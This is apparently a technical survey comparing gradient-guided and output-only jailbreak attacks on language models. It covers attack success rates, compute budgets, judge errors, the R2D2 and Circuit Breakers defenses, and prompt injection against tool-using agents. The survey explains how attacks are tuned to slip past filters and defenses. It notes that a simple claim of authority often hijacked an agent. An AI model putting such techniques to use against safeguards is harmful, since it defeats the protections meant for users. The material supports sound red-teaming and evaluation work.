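Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether they could use an automated attack to harden a model. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), runs GCG during training and teaches the model to refuse the prompts it finds. A full GCG run is too slow to repeat at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts instead of starting the search afresh each time. Each prompt is paired with the target phrase that GCG is trying to make the model produce. At every training step, R2D2 draws eight prompts from the pool, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model's weights. Every 50 training steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

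The weights change so as to reduce the sum of three quantities:

L = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + L_SFT

Here x is the attack prompt, t the target phrase that GCG optimizes for, and r a fixed refusal. The first term grows as the model becomes more likely to write the target phrase, so minimizing it directly counteracts the token-forcing loss. The second term rewards the refusal. The third, L_SFT, is the ordinary loss from training on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. The team started from the base version of Mistral 7B and trained for 500 steps, which took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. Training used 20,000 GCG steps in total, as many as 40 standard runs.

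Zephyr 7B is a natural comparison for R2D2 because the two share a base model and much of their training code. GCG succeeded on 69.5% of behaviors with Zephyr and 5.5% with R2D2, and the success rate of transferred GCG fell from 61.1% to zero. The rates for TAP and PAIR fell much less, from 66.5% to 60.8% and from 58.8% to 48.0%. R2D2 was the most robust of the 19 models against GCG by a wide margin, but 13 of the other 18 were more robust against TAP.

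AutoDAN's success rate also dropped sharply, from 75.0% to 17.0%, although it writes readable prompts, unlike GCG's suffixes. There are two possible explanations, and these figures aren't enough to tell which is right. One is that AutoDAN minimizes the same loss as GCG, and R2D2's training had made that loss hard to reduce. The other is that AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks, which had also become less effective, with the success rate of a set of human-written templates falling from 66.0% to 13.6%.

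Plain requests with no attack succeeded on R2D2 14.2% of the time, more than twice as often as GCG. The training had apparently made the model more likely to refuse a request with an optimized suffix. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GCG could not reduce its loss on R2D2 as it did on Zephyr. R2D2 had become very unlikely to begin its response with the phrase GCG targets, but TAP could still get it to comply in other words.

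This resembles the misleading gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in defenses for image classifiers. A tester who had R2D2's weights and ran only GCG would have badly underestimated the risk. The same tester could also have run TAP, or tried a simple adaptive attack by using the gradient to optimize for a different target phrase.

### What "match or beat" can mean

On some measures in HarmBench, output-only attacks match or beat gradient-guided ones. Averaged over the 19 shared models, transferred TAP came within a point of GCG. Transferred TAP beat GCG on six of those models, TAP beat it on five, and PAIR beat it on three. Most of these wins came on models with little or no safety training, where many methods succeed and some models answer a plain harmful request about half the time.

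On the models whose developer had worked hardest at refusals, the output-only attacks did much worse. The exception is R2D2, which had been trained against the attack that failed on it. This pattern matters to testers because a company about to release a model usually cares more about failures that survive safety training than about those anyone can produce.

Someone who holds the weights can run both kinds of attack, so the useful comparison for them is between the output-only attacks alone and the same attacks with GCG added. On the Llama 2 models, GCG's success rate exceeded that of the best output-only attack by 15 to 23 points. On the other 16 models, its largest lead was 7.4 points, on Qwen 14B. These differences are a lower bound on what GCG adds, since it may have succeeded on behaviors that the other attacks missed even where its overall rate was lower. Mazeika and colleagues report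 success rates for each method and model but not how much the methods' successes overlapped.

### Limits of the comparison

HarmBench standardizes the requests, the reply and the judge, but not the effort spent finding a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used each attack's original code, so GCG could evaluate a target thousands of times as often as PAIR. The ranking could change if every attack were allowed the same number of evaluations.

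The original versions of the black-box attacks PAIR and TAP relied partly on closed models such as GPT-4 to write prompts and score replies. Mazeika and colleagues replaced these with Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker open model, to save money and make compute use comparable across attacks. They acknowledge that this can make the attacks less effective.

HarmBench's results suggest that judging with Mixtral instead of GPT-4 weakened TAP substantially. Transferred TAP kept GPT-4 as its judge, developed its prompts against GPT-4, and never adjusted them to the final target. It still beat ordinary TAP, which used Mixtral and searched on the target directly, on 13 of the 19 models tested with both. The judge may not be the whole explanation, because prompts good enough to work on GPT-4 may simply be better prompts. Either way, the published figures for TAP and PAIR probably understate what a tester who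 saw only outputs could have done with a strong helper model even in 2024, and the models available to write and judge prompts have improved enormously since.

The study has no results from direct gradient attacks on closed models. On the four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, transferred TAP beat transferred GCG by 5 to 36 points, though TAP had the advantage of preparing its prompts on GPT-4. This comparison is useful to an outside tester choosing an attack, but it doesn't show what OpenAI, which has the weights, could have found by running GCG on them directly. The figures for Claude and Gemini are harder still to interpret because the companies run filters, and when a filter blocks a prompt, the tester can't see how the model itself would have replied.

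### JailbreakBench and the range of results on Llama 2

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) appeared about two months later. It tested fewer attacks and models than HarmBench but recorded the number of queries and published the prompts. Members of its team had invented two of the four attacks it compared, PAIR and the random search that uses token probabilities. The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviors, including 27 from HarmBench and its predecessor. It uses greedy decoding, limits replies to 150 tokens and uses Llama 3 70B to judge them.

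On Vicuna 13B, GCG succeeded on 80% of behaviors and PAIR on 69%, a gap similar to the one in HarmBench. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 3% and PAIR on none. Random search, which starts from a handwritten template and a suffix prepared in advance, succeeded on 90%. It needed an average of 25 queries, compared with 256,000 for GCG, though Chao and colleagues point out that the count of 25 excludes the work of preparing the template and starting suffix.

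GCG led on Llama 2 in HarmBench, but HarmBench did not include random search. A random search that used token probabilities and a good deal of human preparation did far better than GCG, so the model's resistance to PAIR and TAP does not mean that only gradients can break it. Gradient methods have improved too. *TAO-Attack* (2026) introduced a gradient-guided method of the same name that reached 92% on the same model under a stricter test than the usual one. GCG's 32.5% in HarmBench is therefore far below what either kind of access allows.

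GCG's success rate against Llama 2 was 32.5% on HarmBench but 3% on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute GCG's low figures mainly to harder behaviors and a more conservative judge. The behaviors can't explain much of the difference, because GCG succeeded on only 4% of those taken from HarmBench and its predecessor. The remaining possible explanations are the judge, the shorter replies and JailbreakBench's system prompt, which tells Llama 2 not to produce harmful content.

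HarmBench's judge probably contributed. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 replies. HarmBench's judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time, against 91% for Llama 3 70B, and wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless replies. Many of these errors came from 100 innocent questions that resemble harmful ones. HarmBench contains no such questions, so its judge is probably more accurate there than this test implies.

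A third large comparison makes the results for Llama 2 harder to reconcile. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged each reply on three criteria, and its verdicts matched human labels for 95% of a sample of 640. The table gives the three studies' attack success rates on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

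| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Mazeika and colleagues | Chao and colleagues | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.8% | Not reported | 31% |
| GCG | 32.5% | 3% | 56% |
| PAIR | 9.3% | 0% | 48% |
| TAP | 9.3% | Not tested | 44% |
| AutoDAN | 0.5% | Not tested | 58% |
| Random search | Not tested | 90% | 88% |

Part of the variation comes from the questions. Chu and colleagues drew theirs from the usage policies of five companies, which forbid some things that models readily do, such as helping with a political campaign or giving tailored professional advice. That is why Llama 2 answered nearly a third of them without any attack. The choice of questions can't explain the variation in AutoDAN's results, from almost complete failure in one study to 58% success in another. The order of the attacks on Llama 2 seems more dependable than any single success rate. GCG outperformed PAIR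 in all three studies, and random search did far better than GCG in both studies that included it.

### Which findings hold on newer models

Chu and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. It succeeded on 51% and 48% of questions, respectively, compared with 47% and 43% for TAP and 46% and 41% for PAIR. GCG therefore still leads the output-only attacks on well-defended models, but its lead over TAP shrinks to between six and eight questions out of 160. Both models answered 39% of the questions without any attack, which leaves little room for the methods to differ. Across the five open models in the study, GCG and TAP both averaged 57% and PAIR averaged 53%.

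GCG took an average of 36 hours to work through the 160 questions on one open model, compared with about 14 hours for TAP and 13 for PAIR. Chu and colleagues warn that these times are only a rough guide, since several of the attacks spend part of the time waiting for commercial services to respond.

The strongest attack in their study was again random search, which averaged 87% across all nine models and reached 100% on DeepSeek-V3, the newest of them. They present this as evidence that black-box attacks can outperform white-box ones, but the attack guides its search with token probabilities, and JailbreakBench lists it as needing them. Like AutoDAN's wins in HarmBench, the result suggests that an attacker with the right probabilities and a good handwritten prompt can do without gradients. It is weaker evidence about attackers who see only text. Random search did worst on Llama 3.1, the most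 recent Llama model, where it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 88% on Llama 3.

In HarmBench, transferred GCG did worse than transferred TAP on most models, and the two later comparisons had similar results. In JailbreakBench, GCG suffixes prepared on Vicuna succeeded on 4% of behaviors with GPT-4, while PAIR, run directly on GPT-4, succeeded on 34%. When Chu and colleagues transferred GCG suffixes from Vicuna to eight other models, the average success rate was 35%, lower than the 40% for asking the plain question. TAP prompts transferred from Vicuna averaged 54%.

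Filters around a model widen the gap between the attacks' success rates. In the study by Chu and colleagues, a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, cut GCG's average success rate from 57% to 9% but didn't reduce PAIR's or TAP's. With all eight tested defenses used together, GCG succeeded on 2% of questions, PAIR on 16%, TAP on 19%, and random search on none. The study reused prompts prepared for undefended models, so these figures apply to attackers who don't know about the defenses.

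The ranking of the output-only attacks has been less stable. TAP led PAIR in HarmBench and, by a smaller margin, on the open models in the 2025 study. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US criminal law, found PAIR much more effective than TAP on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2B, with TAP barely improving on the baseline for Gemma. A tester who chose only one of the two based on an older ranking could miss many failures.

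The choice of judge is still just as important with newer models. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) used two judges to measure PAIR alone and PAIR combined with GCG, which is gradient-guided. On Llama 3, adding GCG raised the success rate from 23% to 79% according to the first judge and from 58% to 92% according to the second. On Llama 2 7B, adding GCG raised the success rate from 9% to 24% according to the first judge but lowered it from 31% to 24% according to the second.

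## Comparisons at an equal budget

HarmBench did not equalize the effort that each attack could put into finding a prompt. Later studies tried to, so they had to choose a unit of effort. Researchers can count calls to the target, replies that the target generates, or FLOPs (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps), and each unit suits a different attack.

### How the unit changes the ranking

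Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, estimated what several attacks cost on Llama 3.1 8B. They assume that processing one token takes two operations per parameter and that computing a gradient takes four more. The model has 7.5 billion parameters outside its token table, so a reply of 256 tokens costs

2 × 7.5 × 10⁹ × 256 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹² FLOPs

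One GCG step, with its 512 candidate suffixes, takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, as much compute as 87 replies. One PAIR step takes 9.7 × 10¹³ FLOPs if the attacker model has 13 billion parameters. The table shows what three budgets would allow for a single harmful request.

| Budget for one request | GCG | PAIR | Repeating the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 calls to the target | A fifth of one step | 100 prompts | 100 replies |
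| 512 generated replies | A complete search, then 512 replies | 512 prompts | 512 replies |
| 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 30 steps | About 100 prompts | About 2,600 replies |

A limit on calls stops GCG before it finishes its first step. A limit on generated replies does not restrict GCG's search, because its evaluations produce no text. A limit on FLOPs favors plain repetition, which gets about 26 tries for each prompt that PAIR writes.

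By measured success rate, too, GCG beats plain repetition when both methods get the same number of replies but loses when both get the same computation. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps on each of 100 HarmBench requests. With 50 replies per request, GCG succeeded on 65% of the requests and plain repetition on 46%. But the GCG search had already used 8.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per request. A thousand replies to the plain request took less than a twentieth of that computation and succeeded on 61% of the requests, or 71% with more random sampling.

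Stronger safety training can reverse the result again. One of the four models was a version of Llama 2 7B that its developers had trained to return to refusing even after it had begun to comply. Plain repetition with a thousand replies succeeded on 9% of requests, while GCG with 50 replies succeeded on 37%. The success rate for plain repetition had roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in replies. Using all of GCG's computation for repetition would produce about 22,000 replies and, if that trend continued, succeed on roughly 23% of requests. GCG therefore seems to have been the better use of computation on this model. It was not clearly better on a Llama 3 model with the Circuit Breakers defense, where GCG succeeded on 12% of requests with 50 replies and plain repetition succeeded on 9% to 13% with a thousand.

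By the same formulas, if every pass covers the same text, computing the gradient accounts for about 0.6% of the FLOPs in a GCG step. GCG therefore uses up a FLOP budget mainly by testing many suffixes rather than by using the gradient.

### Dividing a budget between searching and sampling

An attacker doesn't have to choose between searching for a better prompt and drawing more replies. If a search takes T steps and the attacker then draws N replies, the total cost has to stay within the budget B:

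T · C_step + N · C_reply ≤ B

Standard GCG uses almost all of its computation to search for a prompt and less than 0.01% to generate its single reply. Best-of-N does no searching. To find better ways to divide computation between searching and sampling, Beyer and colleagues saved the intermediate prompts from five attacks on four open models and sampled many replies to each prompt, producing more than 5 billion tokens. They could then calculate what an attack would have achieved if it had stopped searching earlier and sampled more replies.

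Drawing 100 to 200 replies after a much shorter search was usually the way to match the harm from a standard attack with the least computation. It cut computation by up to a factor of 100. At equal computation, drawing more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. How the attacker spread the replies over the search made little difference.

In these experiments, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently ended with better prompts than they started with. With 50 replies, AutoDAN succeeded on 96% of requests on two of the models, but its handwritten templates already worked well on those models at the first step. GCG's search mostly reduced refusals. When a model complied, its replies were about as harmful late in the search as early on.

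With 50 replies to each final prompt, GCG beat PAIR on all four models, including by 65% to 36% on Llama 3.1 8B. This is evidence that the white-box search finds better prompts, but not that it is more efficient, because GCG's 250 steps used about 40 times as much computation as PAIR's 20.

The number of replies can also change which search objective looks better. Beyer and colleagues tried a version of GCG that maximizes uncertainty about the first word of the model's reply, instead of pushing the model toward one agreeable phrase. On Gemma 3 1B, the new objective succeeded on 6% of requests with a single reply, against 20% for the usual objective. With 50 replies, it succeeded on 79%, against 87%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new objective led by 84% to 79% with 50 replies. It also worked faster, reaching 64% after five steps, compared with 46% for the usual objective. An attacker could compute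 the new objective from the probabilities of the first token, so score access would be enough.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the number of replies. Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one reply per request (25% against 32%) but less safe with 50 (73% against 65%). The 50-reply figures are more relevant to a developer who expects millions of conversations.

### Counting operations and filtering out gibberish

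Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, recorded the FLOPs that each attack used and added a second constraint, that the prompt must resemble ordinary text. They counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. For any eight tokens in a row, the filter computes the perplexity

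PPL = ( Π 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) )^(1/7)

where P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) is the share of occurrences of one token that the next token follows, and the product runs over the seven adjacent pairs. Rare pairs raise the perplexity. The filter rejects a prompt if any stretch of it exceeds a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text stays under. Unlike a filter that uses a language model, this one applies the same standard to every target and takes almost no computation.

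The filter blocked almost all the unmodified prompts from GCG and random search. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to consider only prompts that pass the filter. They tested the attacks on 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models, giving every model the safety instructions written for Llama 2. The table gives the average success rates.

| Attack | Access | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
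|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Score access | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | White-box | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Score access | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Black-box | 13% | 13% |

GCG beat PAIR on nine of the ten models, with or without the filter. Requiring natural-looking text lowered GCG's success rate by only four points, although it might have been expected to favor prompts written by a language model. Random search succeeded far more often than either method and also had the best success rate for the computation used. On Llama 2 7B, it used a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs without the filter and 5.2 × 10¹⁶ with it.

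These budgets are not strictly equal, because each attack had its own stopping rule and many runs ended early. FLOP counts also exclude human work, such as writing the template that random search starts from. PAIR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because it used an old attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, as in HarmBench.

### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, 2026) compares seven attacks, allowing each one 512 replies from the target per behavior. One of the seven is the paper's own method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which trains an attacker model using only the target's text.

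The attacker model is LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Instead of writing from left to right, it starts with a row of 32 blanks and fills them in. In each cycle of training, it writes thousands of prompts, the target replies, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores each reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful). IHO then applies preference learning. It pairs a high-scoring prompt p⁺ with a low-scoring prompt p⁻ for the same behavior and changes the attacker's weights to reduce

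L = −log σ( β [ log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻)) ] )

Here π is the attacker being trained, π₀ is the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the attacker may move from the original model. The improved attacker then writes a new set of prompts, and the cycle runs six times in all. IHO computes gradients through the attacker's weights but not the target's.

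The researchers trained one attacker per target on 60 behaviors from JailbreakBench and kept another 40 for testing. They counted a behavior as a success if at least one of the 512 replies scored above 0.8. The table gives results on the 60 training behaviors. Inpainting is the diffusion attacker from an earlier study, without IHO's training, and Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning. The detector is a separate model that replaces harmful replies with a refusal. GCG has no results for targets with a detector because the researchers considered it inapplicable to the combined system.

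| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 68% | 45% | 85% | 57% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 83% | 50% | 92% | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with detector | – | 22% | 10% | 38% | 33% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 33% | 73% | 72% | 58% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 5% | 5% | 13% | 32% | 62% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | – | 7% | 3% | 7% | 13% | 35% |
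| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 0% | 22% | 17% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 15% | 0% | 42% | 12% | 57% |

GCG and PAIR tied on Qwen2.5 32B, but the tie is weak evidence that they perform equally well. With 60 behaviors, chance alone could move a rate of 68% by about 12 points in either direction, and on the 40 held-out behaviors GCG led by 80% to 65%. PAIR's attacker model also normally reads each reply and revises its prompt. To reach 512 replies, the researchers instead ran 512 separate conversations of one prompt each, so the figures for PAIR measure its success with 512 first drafts and no revision.

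The 0.8 threshold affects the comparison as much as the budget does. On Llama 3 8B, GCG leads PAIR by 53% to 33% at that threshold, but PAIR leads by 95% to 87% if any score above 0.5 counts as a success. The order also reverses on the model with latent adversarial training. One possible reason is that GCG leaves the original request intact, so a model that complies answers the exact request the judge scores against, while PAIR's rewording often draws a milder or less relevant answer.

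GCG's complete failure on Circuit Breakers reflects GCG's weaknesses more than the value of access to the weights. Inpainting succeeded on 32% of the behaviors without any training on the target, so working prompts were not especially rare. As with R2D2, a very low score from GCG, even after a full search and 512 replies, is poor evidence that a model is safe.

IHO did about as well on new behaviors as on those it had trained on, reaching 72% on Circuit Breakers. The researchers also made 128 attempts per behavior against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose provider filters requests. An IHO attacker trained on GLM succeeded on 85% of the held-out behaviors, and one trained on Qwen2.5 32B on 92.5%. Inpainting succeeded on 27.5% and Jailbreak-R1 on 22.5%. Transfer was less reliable between models that differed greatly in robustness.

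### What the 512 replies leave out

The budget of 512 covers only the scored replies. GCG first ran for 500 steps. On a model of this size, that would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs by Beyer and colleagues' estimates, enough to generate 43,000 replies. The researchers also drew 50 replies at every step and scored the final 512.

IHO's training is outside the budget too. Each of its six cycles used 15,360 replies from the target, or 92,160 in total. This comes to 1,536 per training behavior, three times the official allowance, not counting the replies that the researchers used to decide when to end each cycle. By the study's formula, writing the prompts for those replies took about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per behavior. Updating the attacker's weights and running the judge took additional compute.

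This accounting therefore most favors the gradient-guided method and the winning black-box method. Best-of-N had no preparation, yet it matched IHO on Llama 3 8B. Limbach and colleagues could fairly reply that a trained attacker is reusable, since IHO needed no further training for the 40 held-out behaviors, whereas GCG had to start a new search for each one.

Their separate efficiency estimate has the same gap. It puts the computation needed to reach a 30% success rate at less than 10¹⁴ FLOPs for GCG, 2.4 × 10¹⁴ for IHO and 9.2 × 10¹⁶ for PAIR. The GCG figure counts only the small amount of computation used after the search has found a prompt. Adding the 500 search steps would move GCG from needing the least computation of the three to needing the most. The PAIR figure assumes 75 passes of the attacker model per prompt, but this version took only one step.

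The baselines came from *AdversariaLLM*, a shared toolbox that Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) built because they considered existing attack code fragmented and often buggy. It includes twelve attacks and seven datasets, and it records the computation each run uses. Bugs can distort these comparisons, and Limbach and colleagues found one in the original code for Inpainting. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also used the toolbox. Shared code makes results easier to compare, but an error in it could affect several studies at once.

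IHO may also have overfit to StrongREJECT, the judge used both to train the attacker and to score it. To check, the researchers rescored the held-out results with HarmBench's judge. On the model with continuous adversarial training, IHO still led Inpainting by a wide margin, 53% to 28%. On Circuit Breakers, its lead shrank from 47 points under StrongREJECT to 10 points, with IHO at 60% and Inpainting at 50%. Much of IHO's apparent gain on Circuit Breakers, the model on which GCG scored zero, therefore depends on the choice of judge.

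### Whether judge error favors one kind of attack

Allowing many replies per behavior makes even an accurate judge unreliable, because false positives add up over repeated tries just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on 40% of behaviors after 512 tries. Giving every attack the same number of replies doesn't make these errors equally frequent, because the attacks produce different kinds of reply.

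*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured the effect on individual attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives. The study also tested a variant of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge distinguished real from false successes slightly worse than chance for this variant. It did better for standard GCG, but still not well. Both versions use the target's gradients, so white-box access does not protect against judge errors if the search rewards whatever the judge accepts.

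In the IHO study, one researcher checked the automatic judge, StrongREJECT, by labeling replies without knowing which attack or model had produced them. The largest error was for Inpainting, a black-box baseline. StrongREJECT had credited it with 36.7% of behaviors on Circuit Breakers (22 of 60), but the human labels confirmed only 11.7% (7 of 60), so the automatic figure was 213% too high. That error does not describe IHO, for which the researchers estimated a correction from about 100 labels per target. The correction depends on how many replies the judge flagged for each behavior. If people confirm 54% of flagged replies, one flagged reply gives a 54% chance of a real success, while three give a 90% chance of at least one, if the judge's errors are independent. IHO kept a clear lead over Inpainting after this correction.

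For the same reason, drawing more replies need not make results less trustworthy. Beyer and colleagues had two people label 400 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. They confirmed 59% of the flagged replies from standard single-reply tests and 54% of those that were the only one flagged among many. Yet correcting for false positives lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 replies only from 65% to 62%, because most of the successful runs had several flagged replies. Evaluators can therefore require several successes per behavior instead of stopping at the first. Adding judges helps less. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviors on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

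Judges can look much more accurate on a different mix of replies. Boreiko and colleagues labeled 2,000 replies from several attacks and models and found that HarmBench's judge agreed with their labels 92% of the time. It wrongly flagged 4% of the unsuccessful replies and missed 18% of the successful ones. Their sample was not limited to replies that another judge had already flagged, which probably accounts for much of the difference from the near-chance results. A false-positive rate of 4% may be tolerable for an attack that gets one reply per request, but it is far too high for one that gets 512, because about 20 of those replies would be wrongly flagged even if all of them were unsuccessful.

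Judge error thus has no fixed direction, but black-box methods are more exposed to it in practice, because they usually rely on a judge during the search and many of them draw many replies. Judge error also depends on the target model. Circuit Breakers makes a model produce incoherent text when the model starts to write harmful content, and Limbach and colleagues found that two versions of Llama Guard rated some of this text as very harmful. Black-box successes on a model with this defense therefore need more checking than those on an ordinary model.

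### Agent tasks that a program can score

Judge error can't explain every black-box win, because TAP also beat GCG in a test that used no judge for the final score. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted both attacks to AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a language model uses tools to handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and chat messages. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email, to try to make it carry out an action the user never asked for. A program then checks whether the action took place, for example whether money was transferred.

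The researchers combined five ordinary tasks with four malicious ones in each of the four settings, giving 80 pairs. GCG optimized 15 tokens before the malicious instruction and 15 after it, for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step. TAP used GPT-5 to write the injections and GPT-5-mini to evaluate them. The researchers repeated each search four times and tested every resulting injection six times.

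On Qwen3 4B, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of the tests and GCG in 23.0%. When each attack had to find one reusable wrapper for many tasks, the rates were 45.2% and 24.1%. GCG matched or beat TAP in only one setting, the email and calendar workspace, and only with the reusable wrapper. TAP was also faster, averaging 0.6 hours per search against 1.5 for GCG, and 2.4 hours against 21.9 when searching for a reusable wrapper. Many TAP searches ended almost immediately because a simple claim of authority often worked on Qwen at the first attempt.

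These times don't make the budgets equal, because GPT-5 is far larger than the target model and the times cover only the researchers' own processor, not the work done on OpenAI's servers. TAP also used information in GPT-5 about how to persuade a model. GCG may have made poor use of its white-box access, since in a smaller test, choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradient.

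Judge errors weakened the black-box attack, TAP, in this comparison. The judge, GPT-5-mini, approved every injection that succeeded on Qwen, but only 52% of the injections it approved succeeded, so TAP could stop early with one that failed. Hofer and colleagues think a better-calibrated judge would make TAP substantially stronger.

The attacker model had an even larger effect. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections instead of GPT-5, TAP's success rate with injections tailored to each task fell from 44.6% to 36.6%, still well above GCG's. On the harder problem of writing reusable wrappers, TAP's rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's 24.1%, so the ranking of white-box and black-box attacks there depended on the attacker model.

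## What the gradient adds, and whether better gradient methods change the ranking

In a small AgentDojo test, GCG did about as well when it picked replacement tokens at random as when it used the gradient to pick them. The gradient may contain little useful information, or GCG may use it poorly. Both versions may also have been minimizing the wrong quantity, since a lower token-forcing loss doesn't always produce the behavior the attacker wants. Several studies have changed the gradient, how the attack uses it, or the loss to measure the effect, and in 2026 a research team had AI agents rewrite the white-box algorithms.

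### A linear estimate of a whole-token swap

GCG ranks swaps by an estimate, known as HotFlip, of how much the loss will change when token v replaces token u. In terms of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for its tokens, the estimate is

ΔL ≈ (eᵥ − eᵤ) · g

where eᵤ and eᵥ are the two embeddings and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimate also has uses outside jailbreaking. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to choose token changes that make a model's written reasoning less useful to a competitor who trains on it.

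The largest term that the estimate leaves out is usually

½ (eᵥ − eᵤ)ᵀ H (eᵥ − eᵤ)

where H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope itself changes. Doubling the distance between the embeddings doubles the predicted change but quadruples this error. An image attack can take steps short enough to keep the error small, but a text attack has to swap whole tokens.

Suppose the loss is 5 − t + 3t² at a fraction t of the way from the current token to a new one. The slope at the start is −1, so the gradient estimate predicts that a full swap will lower the loss from 5 to 4. The swap actually raises it to 7, because the loss falls only over the first sixth of the distance.

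The ranking also favors distant tokens. The estimate multiplies the distance between the two embeddings by how well the swap lines up with the gradient, so a swap to a distant token that goes only roughly downhill can outrank a swap to a near one that goes straight downhill. *TAO-Attack* describes this as a basic flaw in GCG, and its method considers the direction of each swap separately.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how much these errors matter on a task that involves no harmful requests. They searched for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a particular pattern, such as a word or a topic. The search maximizes the activation itself, so it can't fail because of a poor proxy for the goal. For 50 features, they took prompts from saved GCG runs and generated new swaps,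 half from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and half from words to which the model itself gave high probability.

The tokens on the gradient's shortlist were all among the best-ranked 0.4% of the vocabulary. Within the shortlist, tokens near the top improved the prompt hardly more often than tokens near the bottom, though the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones improved the prompt more often. The gradient thus gives a rough idea of where to look but little help in choosing among the leading candidates. It also regularly undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

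On a larger set of 486 features, GCG found a stronger activation than BEAST, which searches without gradients, 56% of the time. GCG did better in the model's early layers and BEAST in the last ones. ADAPT, which combines the two kinds of search, beat GCG on 70% of the features. The gradient was therefore most useful when combined with a method that is weak in different layers.

### Test cases with a known solution

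A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues faced this problem in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), a month before GCG appeared. They tried to make models write toxic words using two white-box text attacks, ARCA and GBDA. Both attacks could add 30 tokens after the user's question. On Vicuna, a chat model with safety training, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

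To find out which explanation was right, the researchers built test cases known to have a solution. They put up to a million token sequences in front of a fragment of Wikipedia text and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. Most sequences led to the same few continuations. The researchers chose a continuation that appeared about once in a million tries and tested whether each attack could produce it. Brute force had already found a sequence that worked, so an attack that failed had missed a solution that existed.

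ARCA and GBDA searched for inputs with full access to a small, old model that had no safety training. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

When Carlini and colleagues attacked open models that accept images as well as text, they succeeded every time. They used projected gradient descent on the pixels to make a toxic opening more likely, and usually needed only small changes to the starting image. Two of the systems pass the image to Vicuna, on which the text attacks had mostly failed. Gradients computed through a language model can therefore be very effective when the input is continuous.

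The image result doesn't prove that equally effective text exists, because an image can give the model internal inputs that no sequence of tokens would produce. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that a better text attack might work on safety-trained models. GCG's results on exact harmful strings supported that conjecture the following month. The test cases are still a useful example of how to evaluate attacks, since they measure how often a search misses an attack that exists.

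### Replacing the gradient and keeping the search

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), an attack that replaces GCG's gradient-based shortlist but still measures each candidate's true loss. GCQ ranks candidates with a second model that the attacker runs locally, then queries the target for the loss of the best ones. The paper counted an attack as successful only if the target wrote a chosen harmful string word for word, so the loss closely matched the goal.

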